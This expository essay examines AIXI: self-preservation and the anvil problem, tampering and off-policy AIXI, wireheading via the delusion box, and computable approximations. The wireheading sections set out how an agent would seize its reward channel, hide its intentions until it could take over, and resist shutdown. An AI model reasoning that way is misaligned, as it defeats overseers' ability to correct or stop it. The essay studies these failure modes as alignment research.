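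Suppose every day in the laboratory carries a 1% risk of destruction, and AIXI begins by favouring the dangerous hypothesis at odds of 100 to 1. After 1,000 days the odds are

$$100\times 0.99^{1000}\approx 0.004$$

or about 230 to 1 in favour of the safe twin. The chance of lasting that long is only about 1 in 23,000, but an AIXI that manages it will be nearly certain that the laboratory is safe, and wrong. Martin and colleagues also prove a limit theorem. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the history it actually experiences, whatever the true risk. An agent that faces a constant risk will almost certainly die before it reaches any limit, so the slide in the odds during its life matters more than where they end up.

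This concerns only risks that AIXI has already taken, so it supports the anvil argument less strongly than it seems to. In another example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps and, in the paper's words, "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless make the same predictions about everything AIXI sees, so their relative odds never change. AIXI can therefore believe for as long as it lives that a jump would kill it.

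An AIXI that has never dropped an anvil on itself is in the same position as the one at the cliff. The theorem gives no reason to think that any fear it has of anvils will wear off, or that it had such a fear in the first place. Whether it did depends on the prior and on what AIXI has learned about anvils in other ways.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A program may stop producing output because it is stuck in a calculation that has nothing to do with anvils. *Value Under Ignorance* reports no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and proposes treating it as ignorance instead. The earlier predictor gave a probability of 0.5 to a 0 and 0.25 to a 1, with the last quarter missing. If that quarter is treated as a chance of death, the sequence has a 25% chance of ending. If it is treated as ignorance, the probability that a 0 comes next is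 somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75, and the agent has no opinion about where in that range it lies. The agent's beliefs are then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one for each way of dividing the missing quarter between 0 and 1.

As a decision rule for an agent with such beliefs, *Value Under Ignorance* uses the Choquet integral, a way of taking averages when probabilities don't add up to one. Here that means calculating a policy's expected utility under each distribution in the set and keeping the lowest. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, as they ordinarily are for AIXI, the worst thing that could follow the silence is a reward of zero forever. Death has the same value, and the paper proves that the two readings then give every policy the same value, so the choice between them doesn't affect AIXI's behaviour.

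It does matter when the lowest reward isn't zero. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that could follow the silence is a reward of 1 forever.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always play safe | Always take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

The pessimist takes the risk because its worst case is no worse than playing safe. This is a disaster if the silence really is death. But the same rule helps the agent on the roof. With its rewards shifted down by 1, its worst case after a jump is −1 in each of the ten remaining cycles, or −10 in total, so it stays where it is for −3. The pessimist in effect treats silence as the lowest possible reward, repeated forever, and shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change its choices.

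Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One could also follow Solomonoff, ignore the silent programs, and rescale the remaining probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, but then AIXI would never expect such an ending. Semimeasures therefore let AIXI expect its own death and act on that expectation, but nothing in the mathematics links the missing probability to the events that would actually destroy the robot.

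### Any learner can die of something it hasn't tried

The AIXI specialist who answered Bensinger about rewired robots also thinks the anvil argument proves very little. AIXI might not learn that anvils are bad for it until it has dropped one, but the same is true of any learning agent, including a human, and has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. The specialist also sees no real difference between receiving no more observations and seeing "black" forever with a fixed reward, which AIXI can consider. On this view, the problem is learning by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are irreversible, and every agent that starts out knowing nothing faces it. One parent who read Bensinger's dialogue remarked that their children would have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake long ago if nobody had been watching them.

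This fully answers the story about a naive AIXI, but Bensinger is more interested in an educated one. In the discussion under *The Problem with AIXI*, he wrote that if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one, his criticism is "very wrong". He points out that no living person has died either, yet people avoid dangers they have never encountered. Some of that caution is innate, but much of it comes from seeing what happens to others and assuming the same would happen to us.

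AIXI can also watch an anvil crush an identical robot next to it. AIXI's own percepts continue when that happens, so it needs a further reason to conclude that an anvil would destroy it too.

Another of Bensinger's readers suggested a way for such a machine to learn what an anvil would do to it. An experimenter would put several machines in a room with mirrors and cameras, and connect them by cables so that each could read the others' percepts and rewards. In time, the shortest program that accounts for all this data might be one that produces every machine's percepts by the same rule. The experimenter would then drop an anvil on one machine, and the others would read garbage from it. A program that made an exception for one machine would be longer, so each survivor should expect to receive garbage itself if an anvil fell on it.

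This could work for the percepts. But each AIXI is already an exception in all its own programs, because its movements come from outside the simulation and the other machines' movements come from within it. A program therefore can't apply exactly the same rule to all the machines. The analogy with the other machines might still cut the extra bits from ten to two, which is enough to save the robot in the earlier example, but nobody has shown that it would.

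### Pain and supervision

Parents warn and punish children to keep them away from deadly dangers. Hutter's proposal for training AIXI is similar. A person watches AIXI and presses a reward button when it does well. Xia adds a punishment button. If the reward drops a little whenever AIXI begins to lift the anvil over its head, it will learn to put the anvil down. AIXI doesn't need a theory of death to learn this, because it only has to expect less reward.

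Bensinger has several objections to relying on training. Some dangers give no warning, so a trainer can teach a robot to keep away from cliffs while it looks for a cure for cancer, but not while it rescues mountain climbers, when one wrong step is fatal. Training also teaches AIXI only what its trainers consider deadly. If it meets a danger so exotic that they wouldn't notice it, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and carry on. AIXI will also observe that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button. Bensinger thinks that a good Bayesian left alone would test whether approaching the cliff is still punished.

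Xia responds to the problem of new dangers by arguing that Solomonoff induction is best at generalising. After encountering eight deadly things that each hurt more as it came closer, AIXI should predict that a ninth will do the same. This is reasonable as long as the ninth resembles the others, since "whatever damages the robot brings punishment" is a shorter rule than one that lists eight cases and exempts everything else.

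A Bayesian agent doesn't test everything it is unsure about, so the objection about testing is weaker than it looks. Suppose AIXI expects to gain 0.5 from approaching the cliff if nobody punishes it, and thinks there is a 10% chance of being punished even when it is alone. Any punishment greater than 4.5 will keep it away. AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is usually considered a defect, but here it helps the trainers. The specialist suggests that AIXI might be easier to bring up than a human teenager, because it explores no more than is rational. But if AIXI thinks unsupervised punishment has only a 1% chance, the trainers need a punishment of nearly 50. They can't solve this by making punishments unlimited, because AIXI would then base everything it did on the most improbable threats.

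The trainers could also build the punishment into the robot, with sensors that lower the reward when the casing is under strain or the chip gets hot, so that it works even when no trainer is present. Pain does something similar for humans. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, although they can know as well as anyone that bodies are fragile. This suggests that we survive partly because of a signal much like AIXI's reward, and not only because we correctly understand what we are.

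But humans also avoid dangers that don't hurt. Carbon monoxide gives little warning, and people install detectors for it because they know what the gas does to a brain and that they think with one. A robot with pain sensors is safe from whatever its designers thought of sensing. To protect itself from the rest, it would have to work out that its future choices depend on its chip. Pain and supervision could keep a real machine alive, and an engineer may not ask for more. For someone who wants AIXI as a standard of rational choice, it is a problem that AIXI needs other people to adjust its rewards before it values its own hardware correctly. (AIXI might also decide to seize the button, which is a separate difficulty.)

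### The dualists who survived

According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on *Value Under Ignorance*, Hutter has always insisted in conversation that AIXI would not drop the anvil. His reason is that for much of history people believed their minds were immaterial souls, and they mostly got along fine.

The historical point is fair, and it shows that a false theory of one's own mind need not be deadly. But those people felt pain, had innate fears and were raised by parents. They could also give up their belief in a soul, as they could many other opinions, and they had a good practical knowledge of what a blow to the head does. Bensinger notes that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction sets it free. If someone took that belief seriously and had nothing else to restrain them, it would be a reason to drop the anvil. Religions that promise a better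 life after death have often had to forbid suicide.

Humans have since found evidence against dualism. When a surgeon stimulates someone's brain with an electrode, the person's behaviour changes, and we infer that thinking is physical. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could make the same discovery if engineers interfered with its chip. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before realising that they had different definitions of AIXI in mind.

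### What AIXI does after an action it didn't choose

The definition of AIXI specifies the best action after any history that AIXI could have produced. It doesn't specify what AIXI does if its history contains an action it would never have chosen. This can't happen to an agent perfectly separated from its environment, but it can happen to a chip, for example if the formula gives "left" and an engineer's magnet makes the chip output and record "right".

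The simplest way to extend the definition is to take the record at face value and continue as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's poor choices are not evidence about the rules of the game. This version of AIXI reads that it chose right, sees its right arm move, and finds nothing odd. However often the engineers use the magnet, the agent will never learn that anything can interfere with its choices.

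Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores its record of past actions. It keeps only its percepts and works out from the beginning what AIXI would have done at each step:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $e_1, e_2$ and so on are the percepts the agent remembers, and each recalculated action $a^*$ goes into the history used to calculate the next one. After the magnet, this agent calculates that it must have chosen left, but its camera shows that the right arm moved. It now has to explain why choosing left moved the right arm, and a good explanation will involve the magnet. The recalculation slows the agent by a factor of roughly the number of steps so far, but Wyeth argues that it is no further from being computable than AIXI.

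Wyeth proves that this agent treats tampering as an ordinary feature of its environment. Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each action the robot carries out when the agent has chosen some other action. As with the rewired robot, $\mu_f$ is the environment μ with this tampering built in. Then for every sequence of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t},e_{1:t})$$

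The left side is the probability that off-policy AIXI receives these percepts in μ while f interferes with its actions, summed over all the actions a′ that the robot might carry out. The right side is the probability that an ordinary AIXI receives them in $\mu_f$, where nothing interferes with its actions. Since the percepts include the rewards, both agents also have the same expected reward.

For example, suppose that in a single step, moving left earns 1, moving right earns 0, and the magnet turns a choice of left into right 30% of the time. Off-policy AIXI and an ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$ both choose left and earn 1 with probability 0.7. Each then has a history in which it chose left and received whatever reward it earned, so their next choices will also match. An AIXI that trusted its record would instead record, 30% of the time, that it chose right and earned 0.

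The specialist's argument about the rewired robot assumed that AIXI knows which command it sent. Wyeth extends the argument to tampering that changes the command itself.

### From the theorem to the anvil

Wyeth extends the theorem from tampering to self-preservation with an informal argument about training. Before the engineers give AIXI any powerful limbs, they let it study the outside world and interfere with its chip in ways that do no lasting harm. For example, a magnet might slow an arm, or a little heat might garble a command. These effects follow the laws of physics, so once AIXI knows the physics of the laboratory, describing how the chip's condition affects AIXI's actions takes few extra bits. Programs that include this description gain weight. They should also predict that crushing the chip would garble every later command and possibly end all reward. AIXI then leaves the anvil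 alone, although it still can't represent the fact that the chip computes its choices.

This is the most convincing of the replies, because it deals with damage to the chip, where the original argument was strongest. It addresses step 3 by giving AIXI experience that does favour the fatal hypothesis. But the argument still relies on extrapolating from mild interference to total destruction, and the theorem doesn't bound how many bits that extrapolation requires. AIXI must also see what its body does, or it can't compare the action it calculated with the one that took place. And the equivalence is with an ordinary AIXI, so an off-policy AIXI with a dogmatic prior would be as badly off as any other AIXI with that prior.

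The theorem also covers only corrupted actions. Off-policy AIXI reconstructs its past from its percepts, so it depends completely on an accurate memory of them. If someone wipes that memory, the agent recalculates from an empty history and cannot detect the loss.

Wyeth argues that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated and that small variations on it would succeed in practice, at least with some guidance early on, though he doesn't claim to have solved every problem of putting AIXI inside the world. A real machine would run an approximation of AIXI that improves with more computing power. When it recalculated its past with a faster processor, it would sometimes find that it should have acted differently, and might attribute the difference to tampering. It could then conclude that more computing power protects it from tampering, which would give it a reason to seek upgrades.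 Wyeth tried to prove that this would happen but couldn't, because the approximations may not converge in a regular way. Such an agent can predict damage more easily than improvement, since it can calculate what a weaker version of itself would do but not what a much stronger one would.

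## Is maximising a reward signal the right thing to idealise?

Suppose AIXI controls a laboratory robot, and a supervisor presses a reward button whenever the robot makes a useful discovery. The button sends a radio signal to a receiver in the robot, which passes the number 1 to AIXI. At first, making discoveries is the only way to get a 1. But AIXI learns how radios and receivers work, and eventually finds that a wire soldered to the receiver would deliver a 1 in every cycle. AIXI's formula gives the wire a higher value than making discoveries, because it adds up the numbers the agent receives regardless of where they came from.

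Bensinger calls this "preference solipsism" and distinguishes it from the anvil problem. An AIXI that drops an anvil on its head has misjudged what will happen to it, but one that solders the wire has predicted the results correctly and gets the reward it is designed to maximise, so it has made no error by its own standard. The problem also remains even if the boundary between agent and world is perfect, because the receiver is an ordinary part of a computable environment.

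This behaviour is usually called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the more common fault of measuring the wrong thing. If the supervisor rewards the number of papers and the robot writes hundreds of trivial ones, the count is accurate, and counting something better would help. That wouldn't help if the robot tampered with the counter. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), most research on wireheading examines whether agents find the exploit in cases where exploiting the reward channel is the best policy under the reward being optimised. AIXI is better equipped to find it than any real agent.

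### The delusion box

Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would seize its reward channel, as the wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes, before Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared how agents with different goals would behave if they could edit their own inputs. They imagine a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. In each cycle the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program $d_t$. The world answers the action with an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

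$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box starts with a program that changes nothing. All four agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to 1 in every cycle |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal reached, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
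| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids constant use |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least p. Working honestly is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

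$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent switches by the time p passes 0.71 if honest work earns 0.6, and by the time p passes 0.91 if honest work earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent switches at an even lower probability. Suppose the goal takes ten steps of real work, two faked observations would count as success, and each step of delay halves the value. Then a probability of $2^{2-10}$, or 1 in 256, is enough for it to switch.

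The knowledge-seeking agent learns the most from observations that surprise it, because these eliminate the hypotheses that predicted something else. But it wrote the program in the box, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output. Once the agent has worked out that the box exists, using it only hides the world, where there is more to learn. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that knows its true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They offer most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular prior, so a better universal machine wouldn't prevent the other three agents from using the box.

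Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the code is either intact or replaced by a simpleton that always sets the delusion box's output to 0. An intact agent with the box always gets a reward of 1 and a damaged one never does, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best for staying intact. An agent that knew all this would guard its hardware carefully to keep receiving a reward it sets itself, which is the opposite of what happens in the anvil story.

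They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It does behave as designed, but few people want a machine that only learns, and its goal gives it no reason to spare the things it studies. Hibbard objects that this goal is too specialised for the variety of jobs people would want such agents to do.

### Six premises about advanced agents

A supervisor who found the robot soldering would take away the wire. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced enough agent would probably prevent this. Members of the team concluded in The Decoder that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

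Suppose a screen shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well things are going, and a camera reads the score into the agent as its reward. On the distal hypothesis, the reward is the number on the screen. On the proximal hypothesis, it is the number that the camera sees. Both fit all the evidence until something comes between the screen and the camera, such as a card with a 1 written on it. The argument then needs six premises:

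1. An advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test one hypothesis against the other at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it.
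6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies the first two by construction. Whether it satisfies the third depends on program lengths. Suppose the proximal hypothesis takes ten extra bits, which gives it a probability of 1 in 1,025. Honest work earns 0.7 per cycle and 10,000 cycles remain. Holding up the card loses at most 0.7, but if it works, it raises the reward by 0.3 in every remaining cycle, or 3,000 in total. The expected gain is 3,000/1,025, or about 2.9, so AIXI tries the card. With only 100 cycles left, the expected gain would be 0.03 and AIXI wouldn't try it.

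Cohen names exceptions to the premises. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards might reasonably favour "the world is a chess board" over a longer hypothesis about a computer that simulates one. An agent with a short planning horizon gives up relatively more reward by running the test. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes such an agent. It plans only to the end of an episode, which it spends sealed in a room with its operator. The same paper gives AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" as the reason AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks.

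One reader of Cohen's defence of the argument accepted that an agent might interfere with its reward, but didn't see how catastrophe follows. It follows because people can remove the card or turn off the machine. Any chance that they will do so lowers the expected reward, so the agent gains by reducing that chance, and making the reward secure enough requires power over everyone who might interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a clever agent would behave well and hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over, because it would be shut down if discovered early. If so, years of good service would be weak evidence that the supervisor's rewards were working.

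Alex Turner and Quintin Pope make the main objection. They deny that training a system with rewards produces a system that wants reward. A monk may know that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them, because they would change what he cares about. A program rewarded for winning at chess may simply try to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. He thinks a generally successful agent must deliberately pursue reward, because it can do well only by testing ideas about what produces reward and acting on the best of them. The example shows that the agent must treat reward as evidence of success, but not that it would prefer reward to success.

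The objection may well hold for some trained systems, but it can't hold for AIXI, which is defined to maximise the reward it receives, not trained to have a goal. The specialist who answered Bensinger also accepts that AIXI might learn to hack its reward signal. Training might prevent this for a while, but the specialist thinks that could be very hard to sustain.

### Replacing the reward

Hutter has since acknowledged, with Wyeth in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Partly for this reason, Hutter and Wyeth let users replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts.

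Replacing the reward with a utility function doesn't by itself prevent wireheading. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function, and it still fakes its observations. The utility function also has to distinguish real success from faked success.

Hibbard's model for such a function is his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of what he believes about them and not because of anything he sees. A film of happy dogs wouldn't affect this, because he knows it is a film. His proposed agent first learns a model of its environment, $q_0$, which is the single program that best explains its history h. It then calculates utility from the model's internal states z:

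$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Suppose a robot has to keep a plant alive, and its utility is 1 if the plant is alive and 0 otherwise. Its model gives the plant a 0.9 probability of living if the robot waters it, and 0.2 if the robot instead programs a delusion box to show a green leaf. The robot therefore waters the plant, whereas an agent that valued the picture would use the box. The history includes the robot's own actions, so the model can attribute the green leaf to the box.

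Alex Mennen has proposed a similar change to AIXI that would give it preferences about what happens inside the environment program. Bensinger expects this to make wireheading easier to address, although the agent would still be Cartesian. He also notes that some wireheading agents aren't Cartesian. Wireheading and the misplaced boundary are therefore separate faults that could be fixed independently.

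### Finding the plant in the program

A drawback of Hibbard's repair is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function can therefore only describe what to look for, perhaps with text, pictures or measurements, and the agent then searches its model for something that matches. Hibbard says that a designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can define utility directly. In the physical world, the designer knows enough to describe people, buildings or plants. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, Hibbard says, a utility function based on a model is impossible.

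AIXI is meant for the last of these situations, since it has to do well in any computable environment. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and a program can predict a camera's images correctly without containing anything recognisable as a plant. One program might track every atom in the room, so that the plant is a pattern spread over billions of numbers. Another might generate the images by a compressed rule and stop representing the plant when the camera turns away. Hibbard avoids part of this difficulty by using a single best program, whereas AIXI would have to find the plant in each of the infinitely many programs it uses.

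In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true, but a model can predict every percept correctly and still give the designer no way to identify the plant in it.

Daniel Dewey suggested a way to avoid writing the utility function in advance. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report his argument that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever generates their rewards, for instance by replacing human supervisors with a more reliable machine. His alternative, a value learner, starts out unsure which utility function is right and treats what it observes as evidence. Such an agent has less reason to press the reward button itself, because a press it caused isn't evidence of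 what people want, just as a thermometer warmed by your hand doesn't measure the temperature of the room. But the designers have to specify what counts as evidence, and if their rule accepts forged presses, the agent can forge them to make its task easier. The designers would still have to describe some part of the world to an agent whose concepts they can't foresee.

### Utilities without a ceiling

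Many goals that people might give such an agent, like helping as many people as possible, have no natural maximum. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) argues that an agent that considers every computable environment can't calculate expected values for utility functions of this kind.

For each n, let N be the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print. Consider an environment that repeats everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies percepts worth at least N. The environment's program needs roughly n bits plus a constant, so its probability shrinks roughly as $2^{-n}$. But N grows faster than any computable function of n, including $2^n$, so infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. The total is infinite, or undefined if utility has no lower limit either, because there are then infinitely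 many large negative terms too. This is true of every policy, including doing nothing, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. More evidence doesn't help, because the construction starts from whatever the agent has already seen.

This result does not apply to AIXI, because its rewards are bounded and it has a finite lifetime or a discount. Nor does it apply to the continuous utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter allow, because a continuous function of histories is always bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts per step. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by capping utility, but has to decide where to set the cap and how quickly extra benefits should count for less as utility approaches it.

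De Blanc considers his most questionable assumption to be that utility depends on perceptions, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. His theorem doesn't cover utilities over the world itself. But a short program can also describe a world with an enormous number of happy people, so utility based on a model of the world probably still needs an upper bound.

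### An addition or a replacement?

Cryptographers could add protection against tampering to perfect secrecy without changing Shannon's definition. AIXI's goal can't be extended in this way, because the robot that cares about its plant no longer maximises the signal it receives. When a delusion box is available, the two goals require opposite actions. A closer precedent is the early requirement for public-key encryption that Goldwasser and Micali replaced. A system could meet that requirement and still leak information about the message.

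A defender of AIXI can reply that the reward just represents whatever goal someone has in mind. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Wyeth and Hutter discuss, holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a received signal. This works in theory for AIXI. If the goal is to keep a plant alive, we can define an environment that gives a reward exactly when the plant is alive. But a reward channel built from a camera and a wire creates a different environment, which gives a reward whenever the wire carries a 1, and AIXI is optimal for that environment.

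The fault therefore lies in the reward signal, and the rest of AIXI's formula works without it. But AIXI was supposed to be a complete definition, and without the reward it becomes an instruction to maximise expected utility under a universal prior, with no utility function specified. Nobody yet knows how to specify one for a machine in the physical world, even for a goal as simple as keeping a plant alive.

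## Does coming closer to AIXI make a real machine better?

Anyone who uses AIXI as a blueprint can only build something that resembles it, and has to hope that a closer resemblance makes a better machine. If we measure closeness by Legg-Hutter intelligence, a closer machine is better by definition, because AIXI has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that this score improves continuously, in principle, with more computing power and data, but only "given the right algorithms". AIXI's formula helps an engineer choose those algorithms only if making a machine's design more like AIXI's also makes the machine better.

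### AIXItl

Hutter proposed both AIXI and a computable version of it in 2000. He considered keeping AIXI's formula and averaging only over environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, but his *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calls the quality of such an approximation "crude". His preferred version, AIXItl, searches through policies instead.

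1. Every candidate policy is a program that outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn.
2. A program could win by boasting, so AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never claim too much.
3. It discards programs longer than l bits and stops any program that runs for more than t steps in a cycle.
4. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

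Hutter calls this a "best vote" method. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose claims have a short enough proof. But it must run about $2^l$ programs, so each cycle takes roughly $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, and $t$ is 1,000,000 steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

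The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares AIXItl only with programs that use at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself uses far more, and another program given as many steps might do far better. Hutter makes a similar concession about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. An agent that knows the distances can check every route, but he says this does nothing to solve the problem until someone finds an efficient approximation.

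The four steps fit into a fairly short program, so AIXItl can meet its own length limit. But it exceeds its time limit, so it still isn't among its own hypotheses. Raising t doesn't help, because AIXItl's running time rises in proportion.

In 2019 Susumu Katayama proposed UCAI, a stronger computable version that replaces the length limit with the ability to stop reading a program at any point. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computing time.

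### Mazes, poker and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI and published the final version in 2011. They replaced each of the two parts of AIXI's formula that take too much computation with a method a workstation could run.

For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over suffix trees. A suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits, looking further back in some situations than in others. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact average over all trees up to a given depth, with more weight on simpler trees, in time proportional to the depth. For planning, the paper replaces the full calculation of sums and maxima with Monte Carlo tree search. The agent uses its learned model to sample hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and samples more of them for actions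 that have looked promising.

They tested the agent on nine small problems: two mazes, a grid, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger behind a door, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card poker game, and a version of Pac-Man with limited vision. The agent started without knowing the rules. It matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms wherever a comparison was possible, and approached the best possible performance on all the problems except Pac-Man.

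| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Extended tiger puzzle | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Pac-Man was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. Its score improved with more experience and with more search.

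Veness and colleagues tested AIXI's design directly by replacing the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each immediate action and then simulates random behaviour. In the extended tiger puzzle, the agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting, then stand up and open the door it isn't behind. Average reward was 3.97 with the tree search and −0.97 with the simpler planner. On the other seven problems, the tree search was never worse, but its advantage was at most 0.05. Planning more like AIXI therefore helped a lot when the task needed a sequence of different actions, and very little otherwise.

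Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to handle real images or sound, because suffix trees are poor models of them. They saw AIXI's role in AI research as similar to minimax's in decision theory, as a principle that defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited and can guide the design of practical algorithms.

### Nearly right on average

More recent agents based on AIXI drop parts of its design. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* describes Self-AIXI, which avoids exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, gives more weight to those that predict its choices well, and uses the mixture to estimate each action's value. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* doesn't model its environment. It predicts the total reward over the next several steps, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels.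 If closeness means similarity of design, both are further from AIXI than the agent that played Pac-Man.

Other researchers train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, using data from random programs with limited length and running time. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds for such a network. They measure the network's distance from the ideal by η, its average extra loss, in bits, on data drawn from the prior.

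Suppose the ideal predictor gives an opening string a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The network copies the ideal perfectly, except that after this opening it treats the next 10,485 bits as coin tosses. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one case in a million, so η is at most 0.01. In an environment that always produces this opening, however, the network guesses for 10,485 steps. If the opening had probability $2^{-30}$, the same η would allow more than ten million such steps.

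Li and Teng prove that the total squared error in an environment μ can grow as $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, while the ideal's error grows only as K(μ). Averaged over environments using the prior, the extra error is proportional to η. They think this helps explain why large language models can score well on benchmarks but do badly on rare tasks.

An agent can make this worse, because its choices determine which predictions it relies on. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that if a course of action appears in the training data with a frequency of only $1/\kappa$, the error can grow as $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, even when the approximate predictor is computable.

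Suwandi also gives a case in which a small prediction error reverses a decision. A safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A risky action gives the same reward with probability 0.45, but the model predicts 0.55. If only one training example in a hundred used the risky action, this error adds an average of about 0.0003 bits of loss per example, so the model looks excellent by that measure. But an agent that plans with this model always takes the risky action and loses 0.05 in expected reward each time.

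If the agent mostly stays in situations that the training data covered well, the error in a policy's estimated value is guaranteed to be at most the probability of leaving those situations plus a term that shrinks with the square root of η. So a network can get closer to Solomonoff's predictor without getting closer to AIXI's decisions, unless it has also learned from the actions the agent will consider.

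### A game the program can't win

These problems come from imperfect prediction. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a game that AIXItl can't win however well it predicts. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can read one another's programs.

The board has two cells, and the game lasts five steps. Rob, the player's robot, starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if Rob has committed to dropping his. To check this, Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer, which must contain a short, standard program that drops the cargo and then waits for one turn. To win, Rob has to move right, install this program,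 make the trade, pick up the \$100 cargo and return to the left cell.

Suppose we run AIXItl on Rob's computer. It receives input from one register and sends commands through another, and Rob's other registers hold its own program. To win the \$100, AIXItl must replace part of that program for a turn, but it can write only to the output register, so it never wins, however many games it plays. A tiny fixed program that Soares wrote for this game wins every time.

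Soares accepts that someone can always invent a game to punish a particular agent. He considers this one fair because Omega doesn't single out AIXItl, and any program that can rewrite itself could satisfy Omega.

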